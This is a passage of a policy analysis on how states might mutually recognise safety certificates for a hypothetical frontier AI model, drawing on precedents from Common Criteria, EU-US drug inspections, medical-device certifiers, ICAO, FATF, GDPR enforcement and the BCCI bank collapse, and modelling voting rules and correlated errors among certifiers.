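Members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept one another's certificates within limits. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, says the arrangement covers certificates up to level 2, plus those that strictly follow a "collaborative protection profile". Such a profile is a detailed list of requirements for one type of product, which members and manufacturers write together, and it can require up to level 4. If a German body certifies a chip at level 5, other members have to recognise the certificate only up to level 2.

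The general ceiling was level 4 until 2014, when members lowered it because they wanted results that different laboratories could reproduce and expected the common profiles to provide them. Even after 14 years of experience with a published standard, they reduced their commitments to each other except where they had agreed in detail on what to test.

Checking a ban on weapons assistance would require tests well above level 2. M's safeguards have to withstand people who will spend weeks trying to get around them, and the evidence would depend heavily on the testers' skill. If AI certification followed this precedent, E would accept A's routine tests and judge the difficult ones itself. A common profile for AI models might let E accept tests above level 2, but the institutes would first need to agree on a method for testing safeguards.

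Some European countries went further under a separate arrangement. They accepted each other's certificates up to level 4 for products in general, and up to level 7 for smart cards and similar hardware if a specially qualified certifier had issued them. Their laboratories met regularly to compare new attacks on chips, which helped them judge products consistently. The EU has since replaced the arrangement with its own scheme. Three or four states with strong AI testers might start by forming a similar inner group.

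The wider arrangement had 33 members after Jordan and Belgium joined in December 2024 (Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events*). Both joined as "consuming" members, which accept certificates but don't issue them. A state that wants to issue them must let experts from other members follow its work on real products, a procedure called shadow certification, and is then reassessed about every five years. There appear to be no figures for how much money or time recognition has saved.

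Members may also refuse a certificate when accepting it would conflict with their own law. The text specifically mentions products that will protect classified information. A defence ministry can therefore insist on its own tests of a firewall while banks in the same country buy it based on a foreign certificate. The exception has little effect, because most buyers don't handle classified information.

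The same exception would work badly for M. E worries that a member of the public could use M to make a weapon, and letting E refuse M only for its own government offices would not prevent that. But a general national-security exception would let E refuse every model, since a weapons-assistance ban is entirely about security. A treaty could let E suspend sales of a certified model for, say, 60 days, during which it would have to give the other parties its evidence or request a joint assessment. Classified evidence would still be a problem, although E might be able to show it to one or two cleared experts from A.

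### Drug factories

The EU-US agreement on drug factories covers only inspections. If Italian inspectors find that a plant near Milan follows good manufacturing practice, the FDA can use their report instead of sending its own people. The FDA still decides for itself whether the drug is safe and effective, and whether Americans may buy it. In the terms used above, the agreement is mutual recognition of tests.

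The EU and the US signed a first version of their mutual recognition agreement in 1998 but never fully implemented it, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). For the second attempt, FDA experts travelled to Europe from 2014 to watch EU officials audit each of the 28 national inspectorates. Abdoo (2019), in *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex*, adds that each regulator also had to promise to keep shared information confidential and to have conflict-of-interest rules comparable to the FDA's.

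The FDA then approved the inspectorates in stages, starting in November 2017 with a group that included France's and Italy's. It approved Germany's in June 2019 and Slovakia's, the last, in July 2019. Other inspectorates often handle veterinary medicines, so the FDA assessed that area separately and did not finish until 29 May 2026.

According to EMA, the agreement excludes human blood, tissues and organs, and does not yet cover human vaccines. Each side may still inspect a factory in the other's territory at any time, although it is supposed to do so only in exceptional cases. In October 2025, the EU began to let its national authorities rely on FDA inspections in third countries as well, but they decide case by case.

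This system has the best figures on savings of the three. By December 2019 the FDA had deferred 157 inspections in the EU after reading European reports, Abdoo writes. Routine surveillance inspections there fell by 25 percent in 2019, according to an FDA report quoted in *MRA*. EU importers no longer have to retest batches of American medicines that the manufacturer has already tested in the United States.

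The FDA's later use of partner inspections rose until fiscal 2024, then fell sharply. The agency classified 144 partner inspections under its recognition agreements in fiscal 2022 and 187 in 2023 (*More FDA Inspections again*), then a record 198 in 2024 (GMP Publishing's *FDA*). In fiscal 2025 the number fell to 61, compared with 1,248 inspections by the FDA itself, according to its *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*. Partner inspections went from about 17 percent of the total to 5 percent in a year, and the cause isn't clear. The totals probably include inspections under the FDA's separate agreements with Switzerland and Britain.

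The FDA also kept visiting factories it could have left to European inspectors. *More FDA Inspections again* reports that, in an industry survey covering 2023, about three-quarters of the agency's inspections in the EU were of a kind the agreement covered. Officials don't always rely on another state's inspections when an agreement lets them, perhaps because they would be blamed if a factory they hadn't visited turned out to be dangerous. A politician in E who accepted A's finding about M would run the same risk.

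For M, an inspection of the developer's security might be the easiest thing to recognise in this way. A's inspectors could check who can copy the weights, whether the developer keeps full test logs, and whether the version in the data center is the certified one. These checks resemble a factory inspection, and E's experts could watch A carry them out. Uplift studies could stay outside the agreement at first, as vaccines did.

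The five years the FDA spent approving inspectorates would be too long for AI. E would have far fewer institutes to assess, but if it took that long, A's testers might be using entirely different methods by the time it finished.

### What exists for AI

No two states appear to have agreed to accept each other's certificates for AI models. Under the EU AI Act, independent "notified bodies" check certain high-risk AI systems before sale, including some that identify people from their faces. Article 39 allows a body in a non-EU country to do this work if that country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets the Act's requirements or equivalent ones.

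Under Article 39, the foreign body would apply EU law, so the EU would be accepting a foreign assessor but not a foreign standard. Notified bodies also have no part in the Act's rules for general-purpose models, so even if Britain signed an agreement, Article 39 wouldn't require the AI Office to accept a British finding about M. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate such models on its behalf, and it might be able to use British testers this way, but it would still make the decision.

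*Looking Ahead*, a policy brief from Oxford by Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (March 2025), proposes ways for the AI Office and the British institute to work together. It sorts tasks into four levels, depending on whether the two bodies would do them jointly (collaboration), adjust their work to each other's (coordination), only keep each other informed (communication) or work apart (separation). Its suggestions include recognising each other's evaluation results and agreeing on who evaluates which systems. A memorandum of understanding could be the first step.

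The brief also proposes aligning how the institutes measure risk, while letting each government set its own thresholds. Each side would accept the other's tests but not its certificates. This would have suited both sides at the time, because the British institute had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office hadn't yet run a technical evaluation.

Thurnherr and colleagues recommend in their brief that each institute work alone on tests that need highly sensitive information or special access to a model, such as pre-release tests for national-security threats. This makes recognition difficult for a weapons-assistance ban, because most of the tests M would need are of this kind. They do think the British work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks could help the AI Office, and that the two bodies could align the less sensitive parts. E might then receive a description of how A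 tested M and a summary of the result, which is closer to information sharing than to recognition.

States that want to accept each other's certificates also need a common standard. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) suggests that the signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, among them the US, the UK, the EU, Japan and South Korea, are best placed to agree on safety thresholds because they have similar values and attitudes to risk. It also suggests that a group that included China would be better suited to standards for managing risks, such as plans for responding to incidents. If so, allies might accept each other's certificates long before rivals do.

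The most recent survey of what governments have in place is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that runs China's main annual event on internet policy. It examined 24 countries, including the United States, China, Britain, India and Brazil. At most seven of them (fewer than 30 percent) had relatively stable arrangements for "mutual recognition of certification, dispute resolution, and cross-border enforcement".

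The project's three leaders work at Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and the University of Cambridge. The writing team came from Chinese institutions and the conference, and companies such as Huawei and Alibaba Cloud contributed.

The finding says little about model certificates, since the indicator combines six things:

- membership of international arrangements that recognise accreditation bodies
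- cooperation with other countries on AI regulation
- procedures for cross-border complaints
- joint investigations or help with enforcement
- rulings against foreign providers
- checks on foreign services before they enter the market

None of these measures whether a country accepts another's finding about an AI model, and a ruling against a foreign chatbot is closer to a rejection. The research also used only public documents, so it may have missed some arrangements. Probably far fewer than seven countries, and possibly none, are ready to recognise a certificate for M.

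Fewer than 40 percent of the countries in the survey had stable arrangements for adversarial testing and safety audits of AI systems. Most states would therefore accept certificates without issuing any, as Jordan and Belgium do under the Common Criteria. Qiao and colleagues advise governments to start with joint evaluations and "gradually explore" mutual recognition of results.

### Choosing the most lenient certifier

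If a certificate from any member opens every market, a developer will want the one that is easiest to get. Suppose ten states can certify M, M is in fact dangerous, and each state has a 5 percent chance of passing it by mistake. If the mistakes are independent and the developer can apply to all ten in turn, it has about a 40 percent chance of getting a certificate, even though no state is lenient. That chance would be much higher if one of the states were careless.

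European countries already accept one another's certificates for medical devices. Manufacturers of riskier devices need a certificate from a notified body, often a private company, which they pay and can choose from anywhere in the EU. The French firm Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose the German company TÜV Rheinland to certify its breast implants. PIP secretly filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone and hid the evidence before the certifier's announced visits. About 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants by the time French authorities stopped sales in 2010. TÜV Rheinland said PIP had deceived it, and French courts have disagreed about whether the certifier was negligent.

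The PIP case shows that a certificate can rest on weak checks, but not that the firm sought them out. A 2012 investigation gives better evidence that a firm could do so. Reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of an invented hip implant. Its file described faults like those of a real implant that its manufacturer had recalled, but the reporters still found a certifier prepared to approve it.

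The EU then made it harder to become a certifier and harder for manufacturers to shop around for a lenient one. From 2013, teams from the Commission and other member states joined the national authority in assessing each notified body, and the number of bodies fell from roughly 80 to fewer than 60. Under the current regulation, a manufacturer may not apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment and must disclose earlier refusals. The stricter system also produced long queues, and the EU had to postpone its deadlines for older devices. So few organizations can test AI models well that a strict audit could leave a treaty with only two or three certifiers.

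Unlike these companies, public institutes don't rely on developers to pay their wages, but a government may want a developer's jobs and taxes, which can have a similar effect. Thurnherr argues that shared standards would make developers less tempted to move to the state with the weakest ones. A treaty could remove most of the choice by assigning each model to the certifier in its developer's home state. The developer would then have to move its headquarters to find a more lenient certifier. Under a market rule with mutual recognition, it could apply in D before E.

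Defenders of mutual recognition reply that members can audit one another and stop accepting certificates from a state that does poor work. Audits would probably catch an institute that lacked competent staff or ignored its own procedures, but they are less likely to catch one that works carefully during an audit and then rushes the next model through under political pressure. If audits took place every five years, as in the Common Criteria arrangement, several generations of models would be released between audits.

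Surprise checks on individual models would help more. E could have the right to retest any model that A has certified, much like the drug agreement's right to inspect at any time. If E retested a random fifth of these models and A had wrongly passed three dangerous ones, E would have about an even chance of retesting at least one of the three. E would need access to a version without safeguards for each retest, so A would have to give up its power to block the tests.

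E's right to suspend acceptance gives A a reason to be careful, because suspension would deprive A's developers of quick access to E's market. But E might hesitate to use the right against a powerful ally, and if it had closed its own testing program to save money, it would have nothing to replace A's certificates. Suspension also comes too late for an open-weight model, because downloaded copies would keep working. States could exclude such models from automatic acceptance and require a joint assessment before the developer publishes the weights.

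## An international body that certifies national regulators

Aviation and drug regulators audit one another in pairs. If 20 states did the same with their AI certifiers, each would have to audit the other 19, for a total of 380 audits. A central auditor would need only 20. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes such an auditor, the International AI Organization (IAIO), which would certify states rather than developers or models. State A would still examine Model M, and the IAIO would examine whether A's laws and officials were good enough for other states to rely on.

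### How a state would gain and lose its certificate

The IAIO would begin by writing minimum standards with national regulators. In Trager and colleagues' sketch, a certified state would have to issue three kinds of licence. A developer would need one to train large models and another for each model that takes more than about 10²⁴ training operations, a thousandth of M's total. Anyone running a data center with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need the third, and couldn't rent those chips to unlicensed developers or for unlicensed projects. Either the developer or an outside firm would evaluate the model's risks, so a state could meet this standard without employing anyone who can test a model.

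The IAIO would then audit each state that wanted a certificate, checking that the state had put the standards into law and could reliably enforce them. In State A, the auditors might ask how many inspectors the regulator employs and whether it has ever refused a licence. A state too small to run its own regulator could have the IAIO monitor its companies directly but keep the power to punish them itself. State C, which has one large data center and perhaps no testers, might well choose this.

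A state would need the certificate to trade freely with members, which would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. Members could also refuse to export advanced chips, models and other AI products to those states.

The IAIO could make these bans a condition of certification. A state usually hurts itself when it punishes a rule-breaker, so each state would rather leave the job to others. With the condition in place, a state that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues concede that the arrangement could break down if an important market left, because others might follow.

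States would also need a procedure for withdrawing certificates and a rule for models that already exist. Suppose B loses its certificate in June, a month after the developer finished M. The developer can move M's hosting from B to D within days, but it can't undo the 30 percent of the training that took place in B. States could reasonably judge M by B's status during the training, unless B lost its certificate because its checks were already failing then.

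### What audits and blacklists have changed elsewhere

The proposal borrows from three existing systems. One is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that audits how well each state oversees its airlines and airports, and publishes the results. ICAO can't ground aircraft itself, but national regulators such as the FAA restrict airlines from countries that fall short of its standards.

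In January 2014, the FAA downgraded India's safety rating, mainly because the country's regulator had too few trained inspectors. Indian airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but couldn't add new ones. India hired more inspectors and regained its rating 14 months later. Thailand, which the FAA downgraded in December 2015, took more than nine years to regain its rating.

These cases are better evidence than the statistic from Trager and colleagues, who point out that airliner accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when ICAO was founded, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. But ICAO didn't start auditing states until the 1990s, and engines, radar and pilot training improved greatly over those 75 years.

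The International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits states' oversight of shipping, and ports help enforce its standards. A ship registered in a state with a poor record risks delays, costly inspections and even detention. Ports have an advantage that E lacks, because their inspectors can board the ship and check the lifeboats themselves. This makes the audit of the flag state matter less.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. It puts states with weak controls on a "grey list" while they fix agreed problems, and puts the worst on a "black list", which can lead other states to restrict business with them. International Monetary Fund economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. The political scientist Julia Morse found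 that listed states made terrorist financing a crime sooner than unlisted ones did.

Trager and colleagues report that 76 percent of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012, but that it is hard to tell how much this has reduced money laundering. For their book *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether firms followed the rules. Posing as customers, they asked thousands of firms around the world to set up companies whose owners would be hard to trace. Nearly half of the replies didn't ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens, which had been under heavy international pressure, followed the rules much more often than firms in the United States.

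Audits and lists can evidently get states to pass laws and hire staff, at least when they have a lot of trade or investment to lose. North Korea and Iran, already cut off from most of the world's banks, have spent years on the black list without reforming enough to get off it. The effect of audits and lists on what companies do is less certain.

### Which states Model M would involve

Trager and colleagues describe the import rule in two ways. In one passage, a certified state must have trained any AI used to make a product. In another, the product's whole supply chain must run through certified states. The difference matters for D, which hosts M but did none of the training.

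| State | Part in Model M | Import rule based on training | Import rule based on the whole supply chain | Export limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Developer's base, 50% of training, sales | Needs a certificate | Needs a certificate | Needs one to import chips |
| B | 30% of training, hosting | Needs a certificate | Needs a certificate | Needs one to import chips and weights |
| C | Final 20% of training | Needs a certificate | Needs a certificate | Needs one to import chips and weights |
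| D | Hosting, sales | – | Needs a certificate | Needs one to import chips and weights |
| E | Sales | – | – | Needs one if access to M counts as an export |

Under the training version, A wouldn't need a certificate if the developer did all of M's training in C, even though the people who decide what M learns and when to release it work in A. A developer with a careless home government could therefore rent chips in a certified state and sell everywhere, and that state would have to supervise a company whose executives it couldn't question.

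The scheme also doesn't settle who examines M. Trager and colleagues expect the states where the leading developers are based to oversee them, which suggests that A should examine M. But M is far above the licensing threshold, and B and C must make sure that their data centers serve only licensed projects. One examination is enough if B and C accept A's licence. Otherwise M needs three, even though all three examiners hold valid certificates. The IAIO could fix this by adding a headquarters rule to its standards, so that A would license M and the other certified states would have to accept A's licence when deciding who may use their data centers.

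Certification wouldn't oblige E to admit M either. Many countries treat ICAO's standards as a minimum and add their own requirements. China's aviation law, however, recognises foreign crew licences and airworthiness certificates if the rules behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's. A similar clause in E's law would make A's certificate enough for M to be admitted, but E would have to choose to enact it.

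The scheme would help most with a developer that threatens to leave. If A tightened its rules, the developer would lose its foreign markets by moving everything to an uncertified state. It could still move to another certified state with a more lenient regulator, but the minimum standards would limit how lenient that regulator could be.

### Whether the leading AI states would accept an audit

The FAA could downgrade India because Indian airlines needed American airports more than the United States needed Indian airlines. With AI, the positions would often be reversed. If the IAIO refused to certify the United States, E would have to ban most of the world's best models and goods made using them.

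The FATF's treatment of the United States suggests that auditors would hesitate to penalize a powerful country. In 2016 its evaluators gave the United States the lowest possible grade for transparency about who owns companies, but the FATF has never put the country on its grey or black list.

Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation or nuclear energy, and they offer several inducements. The states with the most advanced AI industries could have reserved seats on the IAIO's board, as the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology do at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Because the IAIO would audit regulators, foreign inspectors wouldn't need to enter the laboratories of OpenAI or DeepSeek. In their summary, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest starting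 with a few major players, whose trade rules would then draw in the rest.

Those inducements might have been enough for a government that already wanted common rules. But the United States is one of the hardest governments to certify. Its framework for testing frontier models is still unpublished, so an auditor couldn't compare it with the IAIO's standards. A small group of states could begin without the United States, but they would then find it hard to impose the export limits, since American law controls many of the chips.

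The United States and its allies could start the body without China. Members would trust one another more and could share more about their tests. But China would have little reason to adopt standards it hadn't helped to write, and the group's import ban would cover the Chinese open-weight models that many companies already use. Trager and colleagues accept that such a group would have less legitimacy, but think it could set stricter rules alongside a looser global standard.

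They hoped that governments could agree on the structure within six months of a summit. They cite as a precedent the 1944 convention that created ICAO, which 52 governments negotiated in about a month. Three years after the proposal, no group of states appears to have founded an IAIO. The 2025 draft treaty against superintelligence relies less on trust and would put American and Chinese inspectors at the training site. That would give each side better evidence than an audit of the other's regulator, but it would also give foreigners access to the site, which the IAIO was designed to avoid.

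### Banning goods made with AI

A carmaker in D has 400 suppliers, each of which uses five AI tools to design parts or write software. To sell the car in E under the import ban, the carmaker would need 2,000 declarations about where developers trained those tools, and new ones whenever a supplier switched models. Customs officers could check the car's bumpers with a crash test, but they couldn't discover which model had helped write the software for its brakes.

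Forestry partly solves this problem by having companies that sell sustainably harvested wood pass documents along the supply chain, with auditors checking the records at each stage. Trager and colleagues mention digital techniques that could similarly record where a file came from and whether anyone has altered it. They admit that software is harder to control than physical goods. A supplier that ran an uncertified open-weight model on its own computers could leave it out of the documents.

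The ban might also break trade law. World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements let states restrict trade to protect life or essential security, but a panel judging whether a measure is necessary may weigh several things:

- how important the protected interest is
- how much the measure contributes to protecting it
- how far it restricts trade
- whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available

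Trager and colleagues think that controls based on international standards would probably pass if they actually reduced the risks from AI. That condition is a serious obstacle for a ban on weapons assistance. A person who wants to make nerve gas needs access to the model, not to a car that someone designed with it. Keeping the car out of E doesn't directly protect anyone from the model, and E could obviously ban the sale of access instead. The best defence of the wider ban is that it puts pressure on the uncertified state to reform, but a WTO panel might find that too indirect a way to reduce the risk. E could instead invoke the security exception, which gives states more latitude.

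A narrower ban would cover only access to the model and products that send requests to it while they run, such as the tutoring app described earlier. E could ask the app's maker which model it uses, inspect the contract and check the maker's payments. This ban would be far easier to enforce, but it would put less pressure on an uncertified state whose factories use AI but whose developers sell little abroad.

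### What an audit could miss

The United States scored well in ICAO's audits, yet the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX, which had a flaw that contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. ICAO's auditors never examine designs, so they hadn't made a mistake about the plane. The IAIO's auditors wouldn't examine M either. They might correctly find that A had good laws and plenty of staff, and a few months later those staff might overlook M's ability to design a toxin.

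Auditing only laws and organisation would be particularly misleading for AI. Qiao and colleagues surveyed 24 countries and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and compliance. Many of these governments could probably satisfy the IAIO on organisation despite those weaknesses. Auditors would learn more by giving A's institute a model whose dangerous abilities they already knew, as in the sealed reference tests, and checking whether the institute found them.

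The tests that matter most for weapons are the hardest to audit because of secrecy. Trager and colleagues reply that some standards reveal little, such as a requirement to test whether a model will give instructions for terrorism. For standards that would reveal more, they suggest copying the IAEA, which began using material from national intelligence services after inspectors learned of Iraq's hidden nuclear sites following the 1991 Gulf War. The agency let only a few staff see the material, had them sign confidentiality agreements and let governments brief its director general privately. A state could also recommend a standard to the IAIO without explaining why it was needed, although other states might then be slower to adopt it.

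The comparison with the IAEA is only partly reassuring. A government that gives intelligence to the IAEA usually wants it to investigate another country. To get an IAIO certificate, A would have to reveal its own secrets, and would gain much less by doing so. Trager and colleagues expect that leading states will sometimes refuse to share information even where the public would benefit.

Auditors could still confirm, without reading the secret questions, that the tests took place before release, that the testers had a version without safeguards, and that A delayed a model after a bad result. They couldn't tell whether the questions were any good. An IAIO certificate would therefore give E decent evidence that A follows its procedures, but much weaker evidence that those procedures would catch a model that helps with pathogens.

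### The mandates of today's international bodies

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in 2025, is the new body that most resembles an IAIO in name. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. It aims to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026), and Russia accepted it on 18 November, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik (2026).

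Published accounts of WAICO's work do not mention auditing states or issuing certificates. RCC, a communications body for former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI products work together and supporting open-source software. In November, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that 38 countries had become founding members and that WAICO, which was still being set up, would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South (Cao and Sun, 2026).

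WAICO could perhaps write the kind of standards an IAIO would need, since harmonising standards is already one of its functions, but its membership would be a problem. The July signatories were mostly African and Asian countries, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. The United States was not among them. If WAICO began to certify regulators, American officials would probably see it as a Chinese body judging their work. Beijing would see a certifier run by American allies in much the same way.

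In an August resolution, the UN General Assembly (2025) set the terms of reference for two newer UN bodies, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI governance where governments discuss policy. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report in July that weighs the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks. The panel's role is close to that of the UN's climate panel, which Trager and colleagues considered as a model for providing evidence for standards. Such a panel could tell governments which abilities to test for, but it has no mandate to check whether a particular government does so.

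## When national decisions conflict

Even if an international body had approved every regulator, state A could still certify Model M while state E refused it. The right next step for the two governments depends on why they disagree.

### Four kinds of conflict

| Conflict | Example | Whether more evidence can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Different findings on the same test | A's testers report that M can't write working attack software, and E's testers report that it can | Usually, if both examine the same version together |
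| Different limits on acceptable risk | In the earlier hospital example, D and E accept the same test result, but only D certifies M | No, though evidence about the likely harm may narrow the gap |
| Orders that the developer can't both obey | E demands a version of M without safeguards, and A forbids the developer to provide one | No |
| Decisions made at different times | A certifies M in March, someone finds a way around its safeguards in June, and E refuses it in July | Usually, once A considers what E knew |

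National orders contradict each other less often than it seems. In *Hartford Fire*, the competition case about British reinsurers, the US Supreme Court found no true conflict because British law allowed the companies' conduct but didn't require it, so they could have obeyed both countries. Likewise, a developer with A's permission to sell M can obey E's ban by not selling in E. It faces a true conflict only if A forbids something that E requires, which nearly happened with the American limits on foreign testing in 2026.

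One dispute can combine several of these conflicts, and a government may misstate its reasons. If E wants to protect a local competitor, it will probably claim to have found a danger in M. Other states could ask E which test result would change its decision. If E can't name one, further tests would waste money.

### How many approvals to require

States that want a single decision about M need a rule for combining their votes. The theory comes from economics. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) shows that how an organisation combines its members' fallible judgments affects how often it accepts bad projects and how often it rejects good ones.

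Suppose three certifiers test a model independently, and each misses a dangerous model 20 percent of the time. If one approval is enough, a dangerous model stays off the market only when all three catch it. The chance of that is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2 percent, so a dangerous model reaches the market 48.8 percent of the time.

| Rule | Dangerous model passes | Safe model blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One certifier decides alone | 20% | 10% |
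| Any one of three must approve | 48.8% | 0.1% |
| Two of three must approve | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All three must approve | 0.8% | 27.1% |

A majority vote approves fewer dangerous models and rejects fewer safe ones than a single certifier does. Choosing between a majority and unanimity is harder because it depends on how many models are dangerous and how much harm they would do. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) shows that an organisation should require more approvals when more of the candidates are bad or when accepting a bad one does more harm.

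Suppose 10 of every 100 models are dangerous. Compared with a majority vote, requiring unanimous approval would stop about one more dangerous model and block about 22 more safe ones. Unanimity would be worth requiring if releasing a dangerous model did at least 23 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. That seems likely for a model that helps people start an epidemic, but less obvious for one that helps with minor hacking. If only one model in 100 were dangerous, releasing it would have to do about 250 times as much harm as blocking a safe one.

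A rule that accepts any single state's approval is hard to defend. Compared with a majority vote, it would approve almost four additional dangerous models to avoid rejecting two or three safe ones. Yet if each state decided only for its own market, the result would be close to this rule, because an attacker can use M from any state that approves it.

The single-approval rule also needs the least communication. In a 1985 draft of their first paper, Sah and Stiglitz point out that independent decision makers don't have to tell one another what they have rejected, whereas a veto works only if others hear about it. For AI, keeping refusals private would be dangerous. In the example above, the first certifier refuses 8 of the 10 dangerous models and 9 of the 90 safe ones, so nearly half of the models it refuses are dangerous. A second certifier that knew about a refusal would have good reason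 to examine the model more closely. A treaty should therefore make developers disclose earlier refusals, as the EU already does for medical devices.

### When certifiers make the same mistakes

These figures hold only if one certifier's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. But testing institutes use some of the same public tests, and many use AI models to grade the answers.

Automated graders tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one followed from or contradicted the other. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. Together, the nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, while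 nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 percent.

Other tests gave similar results. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones overall, and to 2.9 on a set of safety questions. Better models may not help. Kim, Garg and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance.

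No one seems to have measured this correlation between testing institutes, so 0.39 is a borrowed figure. This example assumes that the three certifiers get the same result in 39 percent of cases because they share a method, and err independently in the rest. If all three must approve, a dangerous model gets through 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 0.8 percent if their errors were fully independent. Under a majority vote, the figure rises from 10.4 to 14.1 percent, and the share of safe models blocked doubles to 5.6 percent. If the certifiers shared every error, using three would be no more accurate than using one.

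Adding certifiers doesn't solve this problem. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes Krishna Ladha's 1992 finding that when votes are strongly correlated, a majority may never become nearly certain to be right, however many people vote. Ladha also found that groups whose errors offset one another can do better than independent voters. States might therefore learn more from a third certifier that used different prompts and human graders than from five more that ran the same software.

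Certifiers that exchange logs can find technical faults, but they can also persuade one another of a wrong conclusion. Each could record a preliminary finding before seeing the others', so that later agreement would count as evidence that the finding is correct.

### A lead authority that others can overrule

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), one national authority can act for many. This lead authority is the one in the country where a company has its main European establishment. For many American technology companies, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

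The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects an objection, it refers the case to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which consists mainly of the heads of the national authorities. The board has a month, or two in a complex case, to settle the disputed points by a two-thirds majority. If it fails, it has two more weeks to decide by simple majority.

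WhatsApp's case shows how much a national decision can change when other authorities object. In 2018, Ireland's Data Protection Commission began to investigate whether WhatsApp explained clearly enough what it did with people's data. It proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million, and eight other authorities objected, according to BIIA's *Ireland fines WhatsApp 225 million euros after EDPB intervenes*. In July 2021, the European Data Protection Board required the commission to reassess and increase the fine, as the commission's *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd* explains. The final fine was €225 million, at least four and a half times the original proposal.

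WhatsApp kept scrambled versions of phone numbers belonging to people who didn't use the app. The authorities disagreed about whether these were personal data, and the board decided that they were. More investigation could have helped with that question, but only a vote could end their disagreement over the size of the fine, which resembled the one between D and E over how much risk to allow.

Eight months passed between the draft and the final decision, so a model sold for only six months would have been off the market before the authorities agreed. The legal dispute has lasted much longer. In February 2026, the EU's highest court ruled that WhatsApp could challenge the board's decision directly and sent the case back to a lower court to consider the merits (Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026)). WhatsApp had called the board an "unelected authority"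 (The Irish Times' *WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine* (2026)). An AI developer would surely make the same complaint about an international panel, so a treaty would need a court or tribunal that could rule within weeks.

The EU has since tried to speed up these cases with a regulation that sets deadlines from the first complaint to the final decision, for cases that begin after 2 April 2027 (Matheson's *New era for cross border GDPR enforcement*). An authority that receives a cross-border complaint will have six weeks to pass it to the presumed lead authority, and the board can settle disputes about who leads (Arthur Cox's *Cross border processing complaints*). States could easily disagree about who leads on M if they defined a developer's headquarters loosely.

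In an emergency, any authority can act in its own country for up to three months without waiting for the lead authority. Norway, which applies the GDPR without being an EU member, did this in July 2023, when it banned Meta from using people's behaviour on Facebook and Instagram to target advertisements at them without their consent. It then asked the board to extend the ban, and in October the board told Ireland to impose one across all 30 countries of the European Economic Area.

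### Bank supervision after BCCI

Bank supervisors divide their work between a bank's home state and the host states where it has branches or subsidiaries. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) exploited this division. It registered its parent company in Luxembourg and held its main banking licences there and in the Cayman Islands, but its managers worked in London. Until 1987, different accounting firms audited its two main banks, so no outside auditor saw the whole business.

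Luxembourg was nominally responsible for the BCCI banking group, although almost all of the group's business was elsewhere. From 1988, supervisors from several countries met regularly to share information, but none of them took charge. In June 1991, auditors told the Bank of England that they had found huge fraud. Regulators in several countries closed the bank on 5 July, and its creditors later claimed more than $10 billion.

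A developer could divide M among regulators in the same way, registering it in one state, giving its security records to another and showing its test results to a third. Each regulator might do its job properly without discovering that the tested version wasn't the one on sale.

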